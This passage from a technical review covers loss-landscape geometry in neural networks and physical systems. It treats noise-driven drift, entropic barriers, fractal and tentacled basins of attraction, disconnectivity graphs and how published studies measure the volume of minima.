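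The runs still ended far apart, at a distance of 38 to 41 in parameter space, and this distance hardly depended on the size of the change. For one starting network, it was 39.4 after a change of 0.001% and 40.4 after a change a thousand times as large, both made near the start of fine-tuning. Two runs can therefore end in the same linearly connected region even when their final weights are very sensitive to their starting points, which makes the weights much harder to predict than the region.

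The results for larger pre-trained networks are less consistent. In MultiBERT, a set of language models with checkpoints saved throughout pre-training, the checkpoint with the most pre-training gave the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks tested. OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, showed a similar effect when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. A vision transformer with an extra round of pre-training had barriers about ten times as large as the same model without it. These figures average only two runs per setting, but they are enough to reject the rule that more pre-training always makes the final region more certain.

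*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model further. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, while GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients. The paper finds no significant drop in accuracy on the straight line between the resulting models at any checkpoint, which suggests that both methods stay in one linearly connected region. Measuring accuracy is less sensitive than measuring loss barriers, as Kwok and colleagues did, because accuracy can stay level while the loss rises. The paper also tests only three points between the two models.

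### Switching off the noise

We can find out which attraction basin a noisy run is in at a given moment by stopping the noise and seeing where the run goes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did this for networks that classify handwritten digits. They saved weights throughout a training run that used random batches, then continued training from each saved point with gradient descent on the full training set.

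Early saved points led to solutions that misclassified different test images. From a certain time onwards, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all saved points led to solutions with very similar errors. Before the freezing time, points saved later led to flatter solutions with lower test loss. The noisy run therefore crossed between attraction basins of noise-free gradient descent, and the basin it started in did not determine where it ended.

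They repeated the experiment for step sizes η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each setting. Stronger noise (larger η/B) delayed freezing, even after they corrected for the step size, and led to flatter final solutions on average. The comparison uses the networks' errors, so it shows when the learned function stops changing much, but the weights could still be changing in ways that keep the function similar. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their flatness measure changes when we rescale the layers of a ReLU network, but argue that this affects all their continued runs similarly.

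### Training held on a low-loss path

These experiments test where runs go without placing them on a known low-loss path. By contrast, Di Carlo and colleagues placed runs on their low-loss paths between Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The curvature rises towards the middle of these paths, and not only in the steepest direction. On one path, the whole leading part of the curvature spectrum shifted upwards. The loss fell near the ends and then stayed almost constant, while the curvature kept rising.

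One experiment started training at points along a path and used a modified optimizer to keep it there. The optimizer takes 15 ordinary steps with random batches, moves the weights to the nearest point on the path, and repeats. It takes several steps between corrections because correcting the weights after every step would remove the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

The runs drifted back to the nearer end of the path, and those that started deeper inside it took longer. The loss was slightly higher at the end than inside the path, so the loss alone can't explain the drift. Smaller batches and larger steps made the drift faster. Runs using Adam or a version of gradient descent with momentum also returned faster than runs using plain gradient descent.

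Without the constraint, runs left the path. The experiment therefore shows that training noise pushes along the path towards flatter points, but not that an unconstrained run would return to the network at the end. To establish an entropic barrier for unconstrained training, we would also have to rule out easier routes around the narrow part. The search method may favour unusual paths, though Di Carlo and colleagues found a similar rise in curvature on straight lines between networks that had shared part of their training.

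### Where the force comes from

A simple model explains how noise can push a run along a valley whose floor is level. Let y be the position along the valley, x the distance from its floor, and

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

the loss. It is zero along the whole floor, and g(y) is the curvature across the valley. Suppose training follows gradient flow with added random noise that is equally strong in all directions, with temperature T:

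dx/dt = −g(y) x + noise, and dy/dt = −½ g′(y) x² + noise.

If the noise were zero, x would shrink to zero and the run would stop. With noise, x keeps fluctuating. If x settles much faster than y changes, its variance is T/g(y), and we can replace x² in the second equation with this average. The average force along the valley is then

−½ g′(y) · T/g(y) = −(T/2) g′(y)/g(y).

This is the slope of an effective loss (T/2) ln g(y), so the run drifts towards smaller curvature. At equilibrium, the probability density along the valley is proportional to exp(−effective loss/T), which equals g(y)^(−1/2).

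The same dependence on g follows without assuming that x is fast. The equilibrium density in x and y is proportional to exp(−V/T), and integrating it over x gives √(2πT/g(y)). Di Carlo and colleagues use the same model, but their force equation omits the factor ½, which would make the density proportional to 1/g.

Now compare this with the low-loss region. At a threshold ε, it contains the points with |x| ≤ √(2ε/g(y)), so its width is also proportional to g(y)^(−1/2). With n steep directions instead of one, both the density and the cross-section are proportional to

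(g₁g₂…gₙ)^(−1/2).

Doubling every curvature divides both by 2^(n/2), which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. Raising each of the 100 curvatures by only 10% still divides both by about 117. Training can therefore be very unlikely to cross a passage even when the loss along it does not rise.

In this idealized case, the two definitions of a minimum's size agree along a valley. The time a noisy run spends in each part of the valley is proportional to that part's low-loss volume under the uniform measure. If the valley floor is not level, the time is also weighted by exp(−loss/T), which is larger in the lower parts.

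The temperature T cancels out of the density because the force and the random motion grow together. More noise speeds up the return to the flatter parts but does not strengthen the preference for them in equilibrium. For a barrier in the loss, by contrast, the odds contain exp(−barrier/T), so more noise makes crossing easier. The faster returns with small batches therefore fit the model, but they measure the speed of the drift, not the height of the entropic barrier.

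The speed fits the model less well. If T is proportional to η/B, the model predicts a return time proportional to the batch size, but Di Carlo and colleagues found that an exponential curve described the growth well. One possible reason is that the loss rises slightly towards the ends of the path. This rise opposes the drift and matters more as the noise gets weaker.

### Which barrier lasts longer

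Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-20 and measured both loss and curvature along the straight line between the copies. Branching later in training lowered the barriers in both, but the curvature barrier persisted at later branching times than the loss barrier. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

Their comparison uses the highest value on the line divided by the lowest, for loss and for curvature. For early branching, this ratio is larger for loss, and for late branching it is larger for curvature. That supports the claim that a rise in curvature remains after the loss barrier has nearly gone. It doesn't show which one has more influence on training. In the model, we would compare the rise in loss with

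(T/2) × (the sum of the increases in ln gᵢ over all steep directions),

and this requires the temperature and the whole spectrum. If 100 curvatures double, the effect equals that of a rise in loss of about 35T. The largest curvature alone contributes a single term to the sum.

### When there is no equilibrium

The agreement between the two definitions depends on an equilibrium existing and on a run having time to reach it. The two-weight network has no equilibrium, because the low-loss strip around each branch of minima has infinite area. With uniform noise, a run would spread over ever longer stretches of a branch and never settle into a fixed distribution, even though the force at each point pushes it towards flatter minima.

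Weight decay solves this by making the total volume finite. A penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) multiplies the equilibrium density by a Gaussian with variance T/λ. If that variance equals the variance of the initial weights, which ordinary training does not ensure, the equilibrium density weights the low-loss region in the same way as the distribution of initial weights.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, note that when the step size η is small, jumping over a loss barrier should take a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/η, while moving along a valley takes a number proportional to 1/η². A run can therefore explore much of one valley before it has a realistic chance of reaching another, and until then the probability that it is in either valley depends on where it started.

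### Noise that depends on the curvature

Noise from random batches is stronger in some directions than in others, because it comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, and these tend to be larger where the loss is steeper. Suppose the noise across the valley has strength Tg(y) instead of T, and there is no noise along the floor. The variance of x is then T everywhere, and the average force is −(T/2)g′(y), which is minus the slope of (T/2)g(y) rather than of (T/2) log g(y). With several steep directions, this noise moves the run towards a smaller *sum* of curvatures, whereas uniform noise favours a smaller *product*.

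Li and colleagues prove a general version of both results in the limit of small steps, for runs of about 1/η² steps. With uniform noise, a run moves randomly along the valley while drifting towards a smaller product of the curvatures. With label noise, which adds random errors to the training targets at every step, the run drifts steadily towards a smaller sum of the curvatures, without random motion along the valley. The theorem requires a loss with three continuous derivatives and a smooth surface of minima, so it does not directly cover ReLU networks.

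The sum and the product of the curvatures can rank two minima differently. Suppose one point in a valley has curvatures 1 and 9, and another has curvatures 4 and 4. The products are 9 and 16, so the low-loss cross-section is a third larger at the first point. The sums are 10 and 8, so a run with label noise can drift towards the second point, where the low-loss volume is smaller.

Noise also changes the odds of training ending in one valley rather than another. Yang and colleagues analyse a model with two valleys of equal depth, one flatter than the other, and noise proportional to the curvature. In their formula, the odds of being in the flatter valley include a factor that grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the noise strength. The ratio of the valleys' low-loss widths lacks this factor, so it could greatly underestimate the preference for the flatter valley. In their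 simulations, the barrier grew during training until it stopped all crossings, and the odds also depended on when this happened.

### Drift along a valley

In the two-weight network, gradient flow stops when it reaches a branch of minima. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained essentially the same network with label noise, updating on one example at a time with a step size of 0.01. Each run fell quickly to one of the two branches, then moved slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the flattest minima.

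Each gradient descent step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error, and this determines the speed of the drift. If we add +1 or −1 to the target at random at every step, the average of r² near the branch is about 1, so u² − v² shrinks by a fraction of about η² per step. For η = 0.01, it halves about every 6,900 steps.

The table shows a run that started at (3, 1), after it reaches the branch. The last column gives the share of runs initialized from a standard Gaussian that are near minima with sharpness above 4.

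| Steps along the branch | Position of the run from (3, 1) | Share near sharp minima |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.85, 0.35) | 8.5% |
| 6,900 | (2.06, 0.49) | 1.2% |
| 13,900 | (1.55, 0.64) | 0.03% |
| 27,700 | (1.13, 0.88) | practically 0 |

The attraction volume of the sharp minima therefore depends on when training stops. Their share of the low-loss volume under the same Gaussian measure stays at 13% because the loss does not change. The attraction basin of (1, 1) changes even more. Under gradient flow, it is a single ray with zero area, but with label noise and enough time, runs that start almost anywhere in the half-plane u + v > 0 end up fluctuating around (1, 1).

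The endpoint also depends on the kind of noise. Arditi and colleagues trained larger two-layer linear networks to copy their input, which requires the two weight matrices to multiply to the identity. When all the outputs had equally noisy targets, the first layer ended up close to a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths. With unequal noise, the layer stretched each direction in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the variance was stretched twice as much. The average loss was the same at all of these solutions. Arditi and colleagues derive the favoured solutions from an approximate effective loss, and their experiments closely match the predictions in the main settings, but they do not prove that training converges to these solutions.

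The weights of large image classifiers also keep moving after performance levels off. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) continued training five convolutional networks, already trained on ImageNet, for ten more epochs. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting weights grew as a power of the number of steps. For such runs, the limit in the basic definition of an attraction basin may not exist, so we must specify a stopping time, as Lindner and Hellmann do for noisy systems.

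We also have to specify how the step size changes during training, because practitioners usually lower it towards the end, which slows the drift. In the two-weight example, a step size ten times smaller makes the drift per step 100 times smaller, so u² − v² would take about 690,000 steps to halve.

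## Basins mapped in physical systems

Physicists and chemists have divided landscapes into basins of attraction for decades, usually with the dynamics fixed in advance. Their landscape is the potential energy of a set of particles, which takes the place of the loss. Each arrangement of N particles in d dimensions is a point in an Nd-dimensional space. The standard way to assign a point to a minimum is to follow steepest descent with infinitely small steps, which is gradient flow. Becker and Karplus (1997), in *The topology of multidimensional potential energy surfaces*, credit Stillinger and Weber with introducing this procedure for large systems.

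### Why steepest descent

Under steepest descent, the direction of motion depends only on the current position, so two paths that reach the same point continue together and end at the same minimum. Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, derive this from the uniqueness theorem for first-order differential equations and conclude that the basins cannot interpenetrate. Each basin is also a single piece, because a descent path joins every point in it to the minimum.

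An optimizer with momentum lacks this property because its next move depends on its velocity as well as its position, so two runs can pass through the same point and then separate. Long steps can have a similar effect by jumping across parts of another basin. Each starting point still has one endpoint, but the starting points that share an endpoint may form many separate regions.

Particles in a box have a finite space of arrangements, so the fraction of that space a basin fills is also the probability that a uniformly random starting arrangement falls in it. The basins together fill the whole space, so dividing the volume of the space by the average basin volume gives the number of minima, which is usually far too large to count directly. This works only if we assign points to the right basins. Accurate steepest descent is slow, so most researchers have used faster optimizers instead.

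### Errors with three atoms

Asenjo and colleagues measured how often faster optimizers reach a different minimum than steepest descent does from the same starting point. They simulated three atoms with four energy minima: an equilateral triangle and three straight lines, one for each choice of the middle atom. They ran each algorithm from 170,607 starting points on a two-dimensional slice of the space of possible arrangements. To compare how much computation the algorithms needed, they relaxed a cluster of 38 atoms from 1,000 random starts.

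| Algorithm | Starts sent to a different minimum | Average energy evaluations, 38 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest descent | reference | 31,672 |
| FIRE, smallest step limit | 3.7% | 822 |
| FIRE, largest step limit | 11.2% | 3,185 |
| L-BFGS, several settings | 6.4% to 16.8% | 215 to 369 |
| Conjugate gradient | 22.9% | 837 |
| BFGS | 23.5% | 1,233 |

FIRE lets the system build momentum as it moves downhill and resets that momentum when the system starts moving uphill. BFGS estimates curvature from earlier gradients to take longer steps, and L-BFGS does the same using only the most recent gradients. Conjugate gradient combines the current gradient with the previous search direction.

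Asenjo and colleagues blame most of the errors on steps that are too long. With a step limit, conjugate gradient produced reasonably accurate boundaries but needed about 50% more evaluations. But L-BFGS with a memory of four or ten earlier steps had its highest error at the smallest step limit. A longer memory also made L-BFGS less accurate, though usually faster.

Some of the boundaries kept their complicated structure under magnification. Asenjo and colleagues noted that they might be fractal but did not investigate further.

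### Errors with many particles

Suryadevara and colleagues studied much larger systems of soft disks that repel each other when they overlap. If the disks cover more than about 84% of the area, they jam, and most arrangements relax to a minimum where the disks still press against each other. Most of the tests used 90% coverage.

To compute accurate paths, Suryadevara and colleagues used CVODE, a differential equation solver that adjusts its step size to keep the estimated error below a chosen tolerance. CVODE also handles stiff problems, where some directions are much steeper than others and simple methods are unstable unless they take tiny steps. The researchers tightened the tolerance until the endpoints stopped changing, then compared other algorithms' results with CVODE's on 10,000 random starts for each system size.

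The fraction of starting points that FIRE and L-BFGS sent to the correct minimum fell exponentially with the number of disks and was practically zero above about 64 disks, or 126 dimensions. On two-dimensional slices for 128 disks, each with 640,000 starting points, neither optimizer assigned a single point correctly. The results were similar for a three-dimensional fluid whose particles also attract each other. The optimizers were reliable only when they started close to a minimum.

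These errors change the apparent shape of the basins. With accurate paths, the slices show smooth regions, but with L-BFGS and FIRE at 128 disks, they show scattered specks. Suryadevara and colleagues estimated the fractal dimension of the boundaries, which is 1 for a smooth curve. At a coverage of 86%, it was 1.40 with L-BFGS and 1.33 with FIRE, but only 1.10 with CVODE. At 90%, it was 1.34 with L-BFGS, 1.24 with FIRE and 1.17 with CVODE, and the uncertainty ranges for FIRE and CVODE overlap.

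The dimension alone is therefore not decisive, but other measurements agree with it. One test measured the probability that a random point, moved a distance R in a random direction, still relaxed to the same minimum. Close to jamming, this probability fell as a power of R with the optimizers, as we would expect from a fractal, which has no characteristic size. With CVODE it followed a stretched exponential, which has a definite length scale. Basins also cut a random line into segments whose lengths had a log-normal distribution, part of which can look like a power law if the sample is too small.

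Suryadevara and colleagues point out that steepest descent can produce fractal basins even on a smooth landscape, and they cite work that found such basins in a model of a single particle moving among fixed obstacles. Their own result rests on two kinds of particle system, so their suggestion that it extends to a much broader family of problems is an extrapolation.

Using a Monte Carlo method, Suryadevara and colleagues also found that FIRE and L-BFGS overestimated the volume of the basins they sampled, and by more in larger systems. Random starting points tend to fall in large basins, and the total volume is fixed, so the optimizers must have underestimated the volume of smaller ones. As a result, they reached low-energy minima too often.

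### Can anyone find the right minimum?

Bautista and Corwin dispute that basins can be mapped accurately. In *Numerically Discovered Inherent States are Always Protocol Dependent in Jammed Packings* (2025), they ran plain steepest descent from 1,000 random starts per system, with fixed step sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². For each start, they recorded the largest step size below which the endpoint no longer changed. This step size shrank so quickly as the number of particles grew that they called it practically impossible to find the true minimum reliably for about 64 particles or more.

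The cause is saddles, which in many dimensions typically attract paths in nearly all directions and repel them in only a few. In Lee and colleagues' two-variable example, a path from (1, 0.001) moves towards the saddle at (0, 0) before turning off to the minimum at (0, 1). Lowering its starting y by slightly more than 0.001 sends it to (0, −1) instead. Bautista and Corwin found the same behaviour with 16 disks. Two runs with nearly identical step sizes followed the same path to a saddle, then separated sharply and ended at different minima.

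*Slow Dynamics and the Geometry of Jammed Packings* (2026) shows that paths pass close to many saddles in turn. The force along each path points mostly in directions of upward curvature, so the path runs along the border between basins instead of away from it. This could explain the exponential loss of accuracy. If an optimizer had a 5% chance of taking the wrong side at each saddle, it would pass 64 saddles on the correct side only about 4% of the time.

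Suryadevara and colleagues agree that assigning points to basins is difficult, but argue that a suitable solver can do it for systems of up to about 1,000 particles. Their evidence on this point is stronger than that of Bautista and Corwin, who tested only fixed steps and expected adaptive steps to help little. Suryadevara and colleagues found that, as they tightened the tolerance, several different solvers converged to the same paths. The largest systems still lack an independent check, because the reference there is CVODE itself at its strictest setting.

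### Where a basin's volume lies

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional basin is far from its minimum. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016) measured this for packings of 32 spheres, which have 93 dimensions once we ignore shifts of the whole packing. Each basin had a spherical core around the minimum, but in disordered packings most of the volume was at distances where only about one in 10³⁰ points belonged to the basin. This tiny fraction can still make up most of the basin because a thin shell far from the centre has an enormous volume in 93 dimensions.

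A basin can have nearly all its volume outside the largest ball that fits inside it without having a complicated shape. In a 93-dimensional cube, that ball holds less than 10⁻⁶³ of the volume, and Martiniani and colleagues found that a cube measured from one of its corners resembled their disordered basins. Suryadevara and colleagues question how far earlier results obtained with FIRE can be trusted, including those of Martiniani and colleagues. When they computed paths accurately, they still found that basins have long extensions, or "tentacles", which narrow more slowly than the corners of a cube.

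The clearest example is a ring of oscillators, where each oscillator's phase is pulled towards those of its two neighbours. The ring's stable states differ in their winding number q, the number of full turns that the phases make around the ring. One group estimated the basin volumes from random starts and found that they fall like exp(−kq²), where k is a constant. Another group measured the distance from each state to the edge of its basin, treated the basin as a cube of that size, and found that the volumes fall like exp(−k|q|).

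In *Basins with Tentacles*, Zhang and Strogatz (2021) confirmed the first result with 83 oscillators. The cubes around all the stable states together covered at most 10⁻³⁴ of the space, so the local method had missed almost all of it. Straight lines from a stable state often left its basin and re-entered it farther out. Zhang and Strogatz compared the basins to octopuses, with nearly all the volume in the tentacles instead of the head.

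Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proved this picture for a ring with a slightly different coupling, which still follows gradient flow. The winding number stays constant along almost every path, so the starting phases determine the endpoint directly. For 100 oscillators, the formulas give the following approximate distances from the untwisted state, q = 0:

- The largest ball inside the basin has a radius of 2.2.
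- A line in a random direction first leaves the basin at a distance of about 7.
- A typical point in the basin is at a distance of about 18.

The straight line from the untwisted state to a typical point crosses about 25 basin boundaries. The basin is therefore not star-shaped, and measuring the distance to its first boundary in each direction would miss nearly all its volume.

We can also use this ring to compare attraction basins with low-energy regions. Groisman's theorems cover a simple case in which the energy is half the sum of the squared phase differences between neighbours. The same displacement from a stable state then raises the energy by exactly the same amount for every winding number, until a phase difference reaches half a turn. The table compares the state with no twists to the state with five, again for 100 oscillators.

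| Region compared | Volume for q = 0 divided by volume for q = 5 |
|---|---|
| Attraction basin | about 4.5 |
| Largest ball around the stable state inside its basin | more than 30,000 |
| Low-energy component, up to 4 units above each state's own energy | exactly 1 |

A random start is 4.5 times as likely to reach the untwisted state as the other state. The ball greatly overestimates this difference. The two states have equal low-energy volumes and identical curvature, so neither measure can predict which state random starts reach more often.

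Zhang and Strogatz argue that tentacles should be common. If every basin fitted inside a cube with half the side length of the whole space, filling n dimensions would take at least 2ⁿ basins. A system with far fewer stable states must therefore have some basins that extend beyond such a cube. The argument requires a bounded space, and the parameter space of a neural network is unbounded. It also doesn't show that these basins have tentacles, since a basin could stretch across the space as one thick region. *Rare but stable* (2026) finds tentacles in a ring of oscillators that interact only with their nearest neighbours, but not in a model of moving oscillators that all interact with one another.

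A project description from the Santa Fe Institute proposes that something similar helps neural networks generalize. On this hypothesis, good minima have basins with far-reaching tentacles that training easily finds, while bad minima have small, local basins. The description gives no measurements to support the hypothesis.

### Disconnectivity graphs

Becker and Karplus introduced the disconnectivity graph, a diagram that uses both definitions of a minimum. It is a tree with energy on the vertical axis. Each branch ends at the energy of one minimum, and that minimum represents its attraction basin. Branches join at the energy where a path can connect their minima.

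To build a disconnectivity graph, researchers first collect minima by minimizing the energy from many starting points. They then search for transition states, which are saddle points where the energy curves downward along exactly one direction, and follow the slope down both sides to find the two minima each one connects. At a chosen energy E, they group all the minima that can reach one another through transition states no higher than E. As E rises, the groups merge until only one is left.

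In the earlier example of two wells on a line, the disconnectivity graph has two branches that start at loss 0 and join at loss 1. The graph would look the same if we made either well much wider, because disconnectivity graphs show heights and connections but not volumes.

The groups, called superbasins, are easy to confuse with low-energy components. A superbasin at energy E is a union of whole attraction basins, including points with energy above E. The matching low-energy component contains the same minima but only points at or below E. Becker and Karplus write that the superbasins together make up the region with energy at most E, which is true only if each basin is cut off at that energy. At a threshold of 0.5, the order in which the two wells rank depends on which kind of region is used.

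In *Perspective*, Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) drew these graphs for small neural networks. One set of networks learned to predict which of the four minima Asenjo's three-atom system would relax to. The loss included a penalty on large weights.

| Hidden neurons | Minima found | Transition states found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

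They also trained a network with ten hidden neurons and about 8,000 weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Its graph had a single funnel, meaning that no high barriers separated groups of good minima. The network misclassified between 13.3% and 16.2% of the test images at these minima, but the misclassified images often differed from one minimum to another.

These separate minima are consistent with the theorems on connected sublevel sets, because the networks had far fewer hidden neurons than training examples and so don't meet Nguyen's conditions. Ballard and colleagues note that applying the penalty to every weight removes a direction in which the loss would otherwise be flat, and that a stronger penalty leaves fewer minima.

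For one of the smaller networks, Ballard and colleagues also gave each minimum a statistical weight that depends on its loss and on the curvatures gᵢ around it. The curvature part is proportional to (g₁g₂…gₙ)^(−1/2), the same factor as the width of a low-loss valley in the previous section, so it estimates low-loss volume, not how often training reaches the minimum. They warn that the estimate breaks down for a minimum with one exceptionally small curvature, which had a large effect on their results.

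Later studies, including *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), have used the graphs for other small networks. For large overparameterized networks, the branches would need a different meaning, because if the minima form a connected surface, the whole surface is one branch, however many different solutions it contains.

### What carries over to deep learning

Jammed packings have mostly isolated minima. Moving any particle in a packing's rigid backbone raises the energy, though a few loose particles can move freely. Overparameterized networks more closely resemble packings below the jamming point, where the particles have enough room to avoid all overlaps and the energy is zero throughout flat regions. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) develop this comparison in *Jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape of deep neural networks*. The evidence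 for smooth basins comes from packings above the jamming point, so it doesn't directly cover the packings most like large networks. A single point in a flat region would also usually have zero attraction volume, as in the two-weight network.

The optimizer also plays a different role in physics than in network training. If a physicist wants to know where a packing relaxes under steepest descent, FIRE can give the wrong answer. For a network trained with Adam, the relevant minimum is the one Adam reaches, and gradient flow is only a theoretical comparison. The fractal boundary that Liang and Montúfar found for matrix factorization with large steps is therefore a real property of gradient descent at that step size, even if gradient flow on the same loss has smooth basin boundaries.

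Suryadevara and colleagues warn against using fractal basins to explain why neural networks are sensitive to their starting points, citing Kwok and colleagues among others. The warning applies to claims about the loss itself or about gradient flow, not to the measurements by Kwok and colleagues, who changed the starting weights slightly and ran the actual training algorithm.

Training could differ from gradient flow more than it appears to. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that trained networks consistently have a few very large curvatures and many close to zero. A large spread of curvatures makes steepest descent stiff in packings. If networks pass near as many saddles as packings do, ordinary optimizers might almost never reach the minimum that gradient flow would find from the same start. Nobody has established this for large networks, and the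 results for packings show only that it is possible.

Even so, an optimizer can reach the wrong minimum in nearly every run and still give roughly the right statistics. In the disk systems, FIRE and L-BFGS shifted the average energy of the final states only slightly, and the relative error shrank as the systems grew. The volumes of large groups of minima may therefore depend less on the optimizer than the volumes of single minima do. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, since in the two-weight network a step size of 0.5 stopped any run from ending at the sharp minima.

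## What published volume measurements count

The physical studies in the previous section measured attraction basins. Papers that report volumes for neural networks usually measure a region of low loss around one trained network instead. They define the boundary of that region differently, and the choice of definition can change the ratio between two networks' volumes by a factor of ten or more.

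### A trough with a wide half and a narrow half

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its low-loss points form a straight trough. The trough's centre line runs along the x-axis from 0 to 100. The trough extends 1 unit to either side of this line where x is below 50, and 0.1 units where x is above 50. Training takes every starting point within 5 units of the centre line straight to that line. The table compares a network at x = 10, in the wide half, with one at x = 90, in the narrow half.

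| What we measure | Network at x = 10 | Network at x = 90 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the low-loss component | 110 | 110 | 1 |
| Area of the star-shaped neighbourhood | 110 | 26.25 | 4.2 |
| Width of the cross-section | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Attraction area of the half containing the network | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Both networks lie in the same low-loss component, so the first ratio has to be 1.

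The star-shaped neighbourhoods differ because of the step at x = 50. Straight lines from x = 10 reach every point of the trough. Straight lines from x = 90 reach all 10 units of area in the narrow half but only 16.25 of the 100 units in the wide half, because they enter it through an opening 0.2 across and spread to a width of only 0.45 by the far end.

The last row compares halves of the trough because a single network's basin of attraction has zero area here. The starting points that lead to x = 10, for example, form a line 10 units long across the trough. The starting points that lead to each half fill a 50 by 10 rectangle, however narrow the low-loss part of that half is.

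### Boxes and connected regions

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights that all give small error and almost identical functions. To keep the algorithm simple, the paper uses a box centred on the network's weights, with edges parallel to the weight axes, instead of the largest such region. The box ends where the outputs would change by more than a set tolerance, so it is a region of similar behaviour. An earlier version of the work, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, ends the box where the training error would exceed a tolerance, which makes that box part of the low-loss region.

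They wanted to find networks with a short description. To describe a weight, a sender repeatedly halves the interval of possible values and reports which half contains the weight, until the interval fits inside the box. Each halving adds one bit to the description, so a box with half the volume takes one more bit to specify. If we bound the box by loss, the largest box around the network at x = 10 measures 20 by 2, and the one at x = 90 measures 20 by 0.2. The second network therefore takes about 3.3 more bits to describe.

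This result depends on the trough running parallel to an axis. If we turn the trough by 45 degrees, the largest boxes have areas of 2 and 0.02, and the ratio rises from 10 to 100, even though only the orientation of the loss has changed. In a real network, the flat directions usually combine many weights, so a box parallel to the axes can miss most of a long, thin region.

The algorithm estimates where the edges of the box are from the first derivatives of the outputs, rather than searching for the edges directly. It adds the condition that every weight contributes equally to the change in output. The estimated length along a weight's axis grows without limit as that weight's effect on the outputs goes to zero.

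Dinh and colleagues measure the whole connected region instead of a box. In ReLU networks, rescaling makes that region's volume infinite, so the volume can't distinguish minima that generalize from those that don't.

Their definition leaves out Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's condition that the networks compute almost identical functions. Adding it back would not make the volume finite, because the rescaled networks used to prove the result compute exactly the same function as the original.

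The same problem arises if we divide a connected valley by behaviour. In this method, we follow the valley from a network for as long as the network's behaviour on a validation set stays the same, then multiply the length of this segment by the valley's cross-section. In the trough, if behaviour changes noticeably after 10 units in either direction, the segments around the two networks have areas of 40 and 4. If it doesn't change anywhere in the narrow half but does change at x = 50, the second area becomes 10. Unlike component volumes, this method can distinguish networks in the same component. But rescaling never changes behaviour, so in a ReLU network the segment still has infinite volume unless we use a finite measure, such as the distribution of initial weights.

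### Curvature in place of an attraction basin

Wu and colleagues estimated the size of attraction basins from curvature. For a convolutional network with 3,781 weights, they added up the logarithms of the k largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which are the curvatures in the k most sharply curved directions.

This sum measures a cross-section of the low-loss region. As in the earlier model of a valley with curvatures g₁, …, gₖ, the size of this cross-section is proportional to

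(g₁g₂…gₖ)^(−1/2).

Wu and colleagues treat the product itself, without the square root, as the inverse of the volume. This doesn't change the ranking of networks, but it squares the ratios between their volumes. If the loss in the trough rises quadratically away from the centre line, the curvature is 100 times higher in the narrow half, so their formula gives a ratio of 100, although the widths differ by a factor of 10. Neither ratio measures the distance of 5 from which the trough attracts starting points.

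Computing the eigenvalues for a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights would have taken too much computation, so they estimated the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This norm depends mostly on the steepest directions, so ranking two minima by it can give a different order than ranking them by volume. In an earlier example, one point had curvatures 1 and 9 and another had 4 and 4. The first has the larger Frobenius norm, 9.1 against 5.7, which would suggest a smaller basin, but its low-loss cross-section is a third larger.

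If the volume is estimated from the product of all the curvatures, a single direction with zero curvature makes it infinite. Using only the k largest curvatures avoids this but ignores all the other directions. Adding a small constant to every curvature, as weight decay does, also avoids it, but the estimate then depends heavily on the constant. With a constant of 0.0001, replacing one curvature of 1 with a flat direction multiplies the volume by 100, and replacing a thousand of them multiplies it by 10²⁰⁰⁰.

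In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also tested attraction directly, but on a small scale. They trained two networks from four distributions of initial weights, with six runs for each combination, and every run reached a solution that generalized. If bad solutions attracted 39% of starts, all six runs would still succeed 5% of the time, so each set of runs rules out only very large shares. The runs also used random batches rather than gradient flow. General experience with training suggests that the true share of starts that lead to bad solutions is far smaller, but the curvature measurements don't establish this.

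A measurement can also combine the two definitions and count only the points that flow to a given minimum *and* have loss below a threshold. The regions for different minima never overlap, even at thresholds where low-loss components merge, but their sizes depend strongly on the threshold. With two wells on a line, well B has the larger region at a threshold of 0.5, where the regions are the same as the low-loss components. At a threshold of 1, the regions are the same as the attraction basins, and well A has the larger one. In the trough, the region for a single network is the line across the trough, with a length of 2 or 0.2.

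### Star-shaped neighbourhoods

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* defines a basin as the points "in a neighborhood of the minimizer" with loss below 0.1, but doesn't define the neighbourhood. The paper explains that it uses this definition only because the volume is easy to compute. The method picks random directions, measures the distance r from the trained network to the first point where the loss reaches the cutoff, and uses

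V = ωₙ × average of rⁿ,

where n is the number of weights and ωₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The definition leaves open which points count, but the formula gives the volume of the star-shaped neighbourhood, as Scherlis and Belrose point out. It therefore excludes points that lie beyond a rise in loss or around a bend in a low-loss valley.

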